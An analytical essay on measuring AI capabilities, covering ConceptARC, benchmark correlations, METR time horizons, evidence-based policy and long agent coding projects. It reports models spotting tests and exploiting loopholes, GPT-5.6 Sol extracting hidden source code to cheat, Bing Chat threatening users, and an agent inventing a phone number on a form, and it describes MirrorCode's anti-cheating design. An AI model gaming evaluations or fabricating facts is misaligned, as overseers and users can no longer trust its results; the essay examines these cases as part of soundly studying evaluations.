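Mitchell now questions how researchers test AI as well as what they test it on. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast episode, she argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, who can't assume that their subjects solve a problem the way an adult human would.

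Her cautionary tale is about Clever Hans, a German horse that became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. The horse had been watching for tiny changes of expression that showed him when to stop. To expose this, Pfungst needed a control experiment that removed the cues he suspected Hans was using. More sums would not have been enough, because Hans would have got most of them right.

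Mitchell's group did something similar with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing and must work out the rule. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 and two other models to state the rule as well as produce the final grid. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Scoring only the grids would have missed the models' other rules, some of which relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle, such as 8 for cyan.

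The score could also understate the models' ability. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they had misjudged its size. Mitchell therefore asks researchers to separate competence (whether a system has an ability) from performance (whether it shows that ability on a particular test).

Companies have since replaced o3, and newer models may state the intended rule more often, but the case for control experiments doesn't depend on those percentages. Mitchell also claims that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a system can do in the real world. This is harder to establish, because her examples show that scores can mislead but not how often they do.

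### Scores that move together

Some people think critics of AI apply a double standard. A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 argued that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the commentary's objection that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's claim to functionalism, roughly the theory that to have a mind is to function in the right way.

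The double-standard complaint has a simpler answer. We can judge a stranger's abilities from a short conversation because we have met thousands of other people, whose abilities went together in familiar ways. If the abilities of AI models also went together, we could reasonably infer a lot from one good result.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If benchmarks measured the capabilities they are named for, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often they did not, and apart from summarization, the rankings agreed about as well across different capabilities as within one.

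Desai and colleagues also analyzed individual questions using a simple version of item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability level and each question a difficulty level, then predicts the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them. One shared ability level predicted the models' answers to reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as two separate levels did.

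This means a "reasoning" score may not measure a distinct ability, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by that score. The tests are more useful for judging whether a model is strong overall, because results on either kind give some information about results on the other. Riemer and Peter's view that an exam measures only an AI system's performance on that exam is therefore too strong.

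The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on this pattern. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model, using the same idea as item response theory but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how steeply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

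A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The further its capability exceeds the difficulty, the closer its score gets to 100%. A computer then finds the values that best fit the published scores. The index can compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as each shares a benchmark with a model in between. This is useful because benchmarks saturate quickly. Epoch AI, which developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, calls it an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together.

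### Why they move together

In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), its head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, offers two explanations. Companies may work on each domain separately, for example by buying training data for each, and make sure every new model improves in all of them. Or there may be an underlying factor of general capability, a little like IQ in people. Burnham suggests that gains on the index might largely reflect increases in the length of text a model can reason about coherently. He also notes that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete correlated highly with the index (on a logarithmic scale) until METR's test became saturated.

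Burnham's explanations lead to similar benchmark scores but different expectations about work that developers have not trained models for. Similarly, a school's French and chemistry results might both rise because the head hired a good teacher for each subject, or because the pupils began to get enough sleep. The results would look the same in either case, but only the extra sleep would be likely to improve the swimming team as well.

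Some evidence supports a general factor. Models have improved at puzzles that Epoch took from an undisclosed game, although developers seem unlikely to have trained on it. In MirrorCode, models rewrite existing software without seeing the source code, and they do nearly as well in less common programming languages as in popular ones. But a computer can check MirrorCode answers, and Burnham says it is less clear how well abilities carry over to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

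Test format may also explain part of the pattern. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests). A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A multiple-choice test of refusal, for instance, ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers. Scores on different benchmarks may therefore agree partly because they reflect skill at the same type of test.

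The choice of models matters as well. The models in the study with published sizes ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A common factor across large and small models may be little help to somebody choosing between two of the best. Similarly, reading and high jump ability are closely correlated among children aged four to sixteen, because older children are better at both, but the correlation mostly disappears among twelve-year-olds.

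### Work that nobody has benchmarked

People chose the benchmarks behind these correlations partly because they were practical to build and score, so they are not a random sample of work. Epoch AI lists four features of the classic benchmark recipe: tasks are text-only, easy to grade, short, and done better by human experts than by AI. Desai and colleagues left out any benchmark that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model. Keeping the charity's books, with a treasurer who answers on Thursdays, would not fit Epoch AI's recipe or meet Desai and colleagues' criteria. The common factor might extend to that job, but correlations among short text tasks can't show that it does.

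Correlated scores also show only how models compare with each other. If one model beats another on every exam and also at bookkeeping, the rankings agree perfectly. But if the better model closes only 4% of accounts correctly and the other closes 1%, neither is good enough to keep a charity's books. Finding out whether a model is good enough for a job requires testing it on that job or a very similar one.

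On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham discussed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with web access. He said a high score means that a model can answer self-contained questions of that kind, and that listeners must decide for themselves how much this would help a working scientist. He wants benchmark makers to choose tasks that people already care about, so that nobody needs to generalize far beyond them.

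His colleague Tom Adamczewski was less comfortable. He replied that it is hard to say what counts as a similar task, and that people will generalize anyway. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than had occurred by the time models scored 50%. He suspects that long, complicated work is inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark.

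Burnham expects more from a well-designed test. In his August essay, he says a good benchmark should help answer a bigger question than whether AI can do one specific task. One of his questions is whether AI can learn on the fly, which Epoch studies by having models play the same long board game repeatedly. The models played reasonably well at first but had shown little or no improvement with practice. Although hardly anyone needs AI to play this game, the test is informative because it compares later attempts with earlier ones, which separates learning from initial skill. An artificial task with a good comparison can therefore be better evidence about a general ability than a realistic job without one.

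On the podcast, Burnham suggested using the same approach to look for generality. Testers could keep one benchmark of boring office temp work and another of video games, both secret, and see whether models improve on both at the same time. He admitted that a company might happen to train on something similar to one of them. Adamczewski doubted that testers could learn much about how an AI system would do as an office temp from its skill at a new video game.

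Critics who say that no single task is enough should also say what would be. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recalls that chess used to stand for thinking, and lost much of that status after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It cites Douglas Hofstadter's view that people redefine real intelligence whenever machines meet the existing definition. The critics may have been right about chess, since Deep Blue could do almost nothing else. But a critic can dismiss any success as "just one task", even after a hundred of them. Someone who doubts that AI can do office work could avoid this by naming the occupations in advance, letting somebody else draw tasks from them at random, and saying what pass rate would change their mind.

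## The case that tests of today's systems cannot settle fears about later ones

The treasurer wants to know whether an agent can keep her books this year, but people who fear AI are usually thinking of systems that nobody has built yet. Christiano, for example, could accept that every system tested in 2026 was far too weak to take over and still see a high risk of a takeover within three years.

Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a book about the AI industry, imagines a machine that could do any job from start to finish. The excerpt admits that no such machine exists and that today's models are not about to replace anyone's whole workforce. But it recommends asking how quickly AI's abilities are changing as well as what they are, and it doubts that anyone should risk everything on the assumption that progress will stop.

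A less capable AI agent can be improving faster than a more capable one. Suppose one agent closed 40% of charities' accounts correctly last year and 40% this year, while another went from 1% to 4%. A treasurer who needs help now should choose the first. A college deciding whether to start a three-year bookkeeping course should pay more attention to the second, which would reach 64% in two years if its success rate kept quadrupling. The rate could not quadruple again, because it cannot exceed 100%.

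OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. This can be read as reassuring, because the agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, or as worrying, because their success rate doubled in seven months.

### What a low score leaves open

A test result applies to the model tested, and developers often release new models before testers have finished testing the old ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one model typically takes at least one or two weeks. In May 2026, three recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, still had no published result.

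A low score may also reflect a poor set-up, since a test shows only what a model can do with the set-up it was given. Specialists call the effort to get the best performance out of a model "elicitation". When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old system and the new one. Two did significantly better in the old system, apparently because its harness suited them.

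Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release.

Even a long record without accidents can mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. The nine flights were only weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine in a row would still go well 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

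### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, so governments have to decide what to do while that evidence is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

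The dilemma is harder when safeguards take longer to build than models. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build and a dangerous model is two years away. If the government waits for a test to reveal the danger, people will live with the model for three years before the safeguard is ready. Starting now would cut that to one year. But if the dangerous model never arrives, the government will have paid for a safeguard that nobody needed.

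Casper and colleagues think that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes that evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Safety tests can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability.

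Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a reason to be suspicious when a company with money at stake asks for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong. Casper and colleagues chose cases such as tobacco and the ozone layer, where the danger turned out to be real. A fair estimate of how often calls for more evidence are mistaken would also include technologies that turned out to be harmless.

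Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of rule differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

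Some developers would object that the paperwork is a burden, or that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the information persuades a government to go further, it has served its purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, also calls for developer reporting that generates evidence. Although each report would describe only the systems of its day, a series of reports would reveal a trend.

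### METR's time horizon

The best-known AI trend comes from METR, which tracks the "time horizon" of models. This is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes.

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the influence of one very slow person. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

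P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(H / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% horizon, and s is the slope, the amount the exponent changes each time t doubles. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

On METR's older set of 170 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two points are enough to recover the curve:

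- For an 80% chance of success, e to the power of the exponent must be 0.25, so s × log₂(H / t) must equal ln 4, or 1.39.
- 289 minutes is 10.7 times 27 minutes, which is 3.42 doublings.
- The slope is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4 per doubling.
- An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. Multiplying 0.73 by the slope gives about 0.3, and 1 / (1 + e^0.3) is about 43%.

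The curve is quite flat, so the 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks an agent can be trusted with. Opus 4.5 would fail one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes, but it would complete more than two in five that take a whole working day. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

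A model with a 43% success rate on eight-hour tasks may also succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A tester also cannot make a task longer by adding more of the same work. Matching a thousand receipts might take a bookkeeper a week, but METR would count it as a short task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

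### How fast the horizon grows

METR published a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026. How quickly the leading models' 50% horizon doubles depends on the set of tasks and the starting year.

| Models released since | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days* |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*METR did not run the models from before 2023 on the newer tasks, so this figure uses their older results.

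These differences matter for forecasts. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the newer tasks, the leading model a year later would have a horizon of about 19 hours at the slower rate and 93 hours at the faster one. The faster rate is based on a shorter period, and METR gives no confidence interval for it. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

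The measurements become unreliable as models improve, because METR needs tasks that the best models fail. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and relied on estimates for the others. It put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was extremely noisy.

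Cheating made the problem worse in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five working years.

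METR called none of these figures robust. It still concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. This may well be right, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it cannot also be independent evidence that the trend is continuing.

METR has since published a harder test, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented it on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a time horizon of about a working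 week for models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand and given without an uncertainty interval.

Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that the models tested were weak at this kind of work, but METR will need to repeat the tasks with later models to see a trend in judgement.

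### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics of METR's chart doubt that it measures anything of practical importance. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but objects to ranking their difficulty by how long people take, and to the 50% threshold. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR itself lists several ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, none requires dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes.

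Some of these objections affect the level more than the trend. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as typical ones, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong if the timings were more exaggerated for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible because METR estimated most of the timings for long tasks. As for the threshold, Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the 80% horizon is shorter but also grows exponentially.

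*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so METR's own measurements may be off by less. Still, a gap this large is good evidence that horizons on tidy tasks greatly overstate what agents can reliably do in a research company.

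It is less clear whether the trend is also slower on real work. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October the figures were 46% and 35%. If a logistic curve fits these numbers, the agents' horizon doubled every two and a half to five months over that period, which is close to METR's rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could have moved the success rates in either direction.

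### Forecasts that nothing could refute

If no test of a present system can count against a fear, it is fair to ask what evidence could. Someone who answers every failed test with "wait for the next model" is no longer making a claim about the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful, because there are "no past data to calibrate our predictions".

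A forecast about later systems can be testable, though. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. A horizon still at six hours in December would have meant her forecast was too high. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that it was much too low.

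Trends can also count against alarm. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's first results were evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts. The leading model then had a horizon of about an hour. If horizons doubled every seven months, they would not reach a working month until about mid-2029. Growth has since been faster, so the same method would now give an earlier date.

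Cotra's forecast was only about ability, but people who fear a takeover also assume that capable systems would pursue harmful goals and that people would fail to stop them. A longer time horizon is little evidence of either. Casper and colleagues defend early warnings partly because they lead people to investigate. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anybody had detected it, and the prediction led researchers to look for it. A warning about AI can be useful in the same way if it specifies what to look for.

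### Trends that bend

Any exponential trend in a finite world eventually slows, and nobody can tell from the early part when it will. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. But the beginning of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too, and fitting one to slightly different data would give very different ceilings. The book excerpt in Obsolete gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who reads one well-known result as showing that halving a model's error rate took a million times more computing power.

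People who worry about later systems can reply that progress may also speed up. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for signs of such acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

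In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains why she fears recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems. If each model helps build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, but with great uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the scores cover easily checked tasks and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. This is the selective disclosure that Casper and colleagues complain about, and it weakens the public case for both alarm and calm.

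### Vinsel's charge

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's sales claims but presents the promised benefits as dangers. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's investors like to hear that the company is extraordinarily good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls minds repeats that claim, even though the product may not work that well. Vice has applied the term to talk of AI killing everyone.

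According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complained in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, and neglect what is hurting people now.

The charge is fair when a warning depends on a company's word. If somebody heard Brockman welcome the AGI era and concluded that mass unemployment was imminent, testing GPT-6 Astra on ordinary jobs would help correct that impression. The charge is less persuasive against a warning based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that also publishes results unflattering to the companies. But METR is not completely independent of them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that it receives free computing credits from the major AI companies, which compete for the longest time horizon. The same chart can alarm one reader and persuade another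 to invest, and neither reaction shows whether it is accurate. A warning should be judged by whether the evidence would still support it if nobody believed the company's announcements.

### How much time adoption leaves

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for calm. They think slow adoption will give society time to respond. Even if a model could close any charity's accounts, treasurers, auditors and regulators would still have to be persuaded to accept it. On this view, models' capabilities could improve quickly while the effects on bookkeepers came more slowly.

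Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. These figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from letting an agent run the accounts.

The argument is weaker for uses that need nobody's permission. An agent that finds security flaws is useful to a thief before any bank has agreed to adopt it. When Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an app, the run cost about $1,000, most of it spent checking the app's status. Building and submitting the app cost only $25. A spammer could start at that price immediately, while Apple would need time to change its review process.

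Slow adoption may also give little protection inside the AI companies, which are the first to use their own systems. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, 62% more than in September. Use was this high even though agents often failed when working alone. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, and OpenAI still describes people as central to its research.

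## What one large engineering project shows

OpenAI's figures describe agents doing a company's everyday work. In a demonstration, by contrast, an engineer gives agents one enormous job, lets them work for days or weeks, and publishes whatever they produce. In early 2026, agents wrote a compiler, a web browser and a replacement for a popular web framework this way.

A modest conclusion from such work is that agents that can build one large program can probably build another. The evidence is fairly good when the next program comes with thorough tests, and much weaker when it doesn't. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses agents that rebuilt existing programs without seeing the original code. Clark suggests the much broader possibility that agents might learn to reproduce whatever they interact with, and so "bootstrap their own form of industrial civilization".

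### Carlini's compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. They worked for two weeks without internet access and produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the compiler can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites and can compile the video game Doom.

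Carlini left the coding to the agents but did a lot of work to support them, mostly on the tests they used to check their progress. When they kept breaking old features while adding new ones, he set up automatic checks to stop them. When they reached the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed to run, the fault had to involve the remainder, so each agent could look for a different bug in different files. This clever piece of engineering was Carlini's, and the trade press noticed the distinction between his work and the agents', as in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026).

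Carlini also lists what the compiler can't do. On ordinary PC processors, it uses GCC to compile the code for one step of starting Linux, because its own code for that step exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. It lacks a dependable assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, so he used GCC's for his demonstration. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimization switched off. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but had limited success, because new features and fixes often broke something else.

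Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). He thinks AI is automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

Carlini has set this task for the whole Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. This sequence is better evidence of progress than the single success because the goal stayed the same, though it only covers writing C compilers, and Carlini's harness may have improved too.

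### Cursor's browser

Cursor makes a code editor with AI agents built in. In January 2026, its engineer Wilson Lin set hundreds of agents to work building a web browser, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that the agents wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. He mentions trillions of tokens but doesn't say what they cost.

Much of Lin's account is about organising the agents. At first they all had equal status and claimed tasks by locking entries in a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because most were waiting for a lock. Removing the locks made the system sturdier, but the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin had more success with a hierarchy. Planners divided up the job, workers each finished one task without dealing with the rest, and a judge decided at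 the end of each cycle whether to continue. He found that the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model, and that getting them right took extensive experimentation. A manager who used the same model without Lin's prompts might have got a much worse browser.

Kapoor and colleagues describe the browser as able to display simple websites but far from ready for general use. R&D World reports that it showed Wikipedia and CNN with black boxes in place of some visuals. The magazine also objects to the label "from scratch", because the code uses Mozilla's Servo browser engine and an existing library for laying out pages. This reuse matters a great deal to anyone measuring how much the agents built themselves.

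The browser was still a surprise. Only days earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full web browser mostly with AI by 2029, as he recalls in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a note named after Lin's post. Whether Lin beat the prediction by three years depends on what counts as a full browser.

### Why a Linux compiler can fail at "hello world"

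People who tried the two programs soon filed complaints. Kapoor and colleagues cite reports that the compiler, as supplied, could not compile "hello world", usually a beginner's first program, and that the browser froze on its welcome page when built with the standard script.

The compiler could build Linux but failed on "hello world", a beginner's exercise. This is probably because the kernel includes almost everything it needs, while "hello world" relies on library files that the compiler must find on the user's machine. Carlini's agents had worked for two weeks in containers he had prepared, so they had little reason to make the compiler work anywhere else.

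The critics were judging the software as a product, so their complaints don't refute the admirers, who were impressed by how long the agents had worked productively. Kapoor and colleagues criticized the experimenters for not saying whether they were measuring the quality of the product or how long agents could work productively. That seems a little hard on Carlini, who described his project as a test of what models can "just barely achieve" and warned that the compiler was not a drop-in replacement for a real one.

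Cloudflare's vinext, also from February 2026, led to a similar disagreement. An engineer, Faulkner, used Claude to reimplement Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, on top of a build tool called Vite. He advertised 94% coverage of Next.js for about $1,100. Kapoor and colleagues report that later analyses found persistent security weaknesses. Coverage is a count of features, so an insecure login page can still add to the total. The analysts also doubted that the result would carry over to other kinds of software, because so much depended on tests and infrastructure that people had already built for Next.js and Vite.

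### An app for breathing exercises

Kapoor and colleagues designed their App Store experiment to test work that coding projects leave out. The app was deliberately simple, a guide to breathing exercises. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw, also had to sign the app digitally, publish a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review by people it didn't control.

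The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes. Apple took ten days to approve it, and the agent spent most of the $1,000 checking for news every five minutes. Partway through, without any instruction to save money, it changed how it checked and cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

Before the run, the researchers spent about eight hours and $50 on the set-up and held two rehearsals. They stepped in five times during the run. Four of those times were due to Apple's rules, such as a login step that software isn't allowed to approve, or to faults in the set-up. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. The agent also made up a phone number on Apple's form. Nobody caught this error at the time, and Apple approved the app anyway. The published app works well, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

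The experiment met the researchers' criterion for success, which was publication. But Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could answer one. A charity's treasurer would probably worry more about the phone number than the sound switch, because an agent that invents a missing fact to finish a form might do the same in her annual accounts.

### Twenty-five programs to rebuild

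Each of these projects is a single case with its own tests and its own kind of help. Epoch AI and METR built a benchmark to measure how often agents succeed at large programs under the same conditions. The benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, contains 25 existing programs, ranging from small command-line utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools.

For each program, the agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy that it can run but not read. Without internet access, it must write a new program that produces exactly the same output. With a calendar utility, for instance, it could run the original for February 2024, look at the output, and write code that prints the same thing.

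The design blocks several ways of cheating. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing a list of known answers. The scorer runs the new program in a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original program, so the new one can't secretly call it. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current set-up. A program counts as solved only if it passes every test.

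Many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 a task, but a single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took the agent 19 days. In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, and Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks to rebuild it. The task still doesn't count as solved, because the best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on a rare case involving dates.

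At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model tested reliably rebuilt the small programs, and even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI thinks the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

Accounts conflict on whether any model rebuilt the large programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them, but the MirrorCode paper, as Clark quotes it, counts Opus 4.7 as having rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. The two accounts may be using different standards, since the paper also describes the rebuilt versions of gotree as successes. Across all models and runs, agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and came within 1% on four more. They struggled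 most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code.

Since the originals are open-source, the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation doesn't dominate the results but may contribute to them. The successes are stronger evidence than the failures, because a famous program is likely to be both well memorised and hard to rebuild, so memory could help an agent a great deal without getting it to a perfect score.

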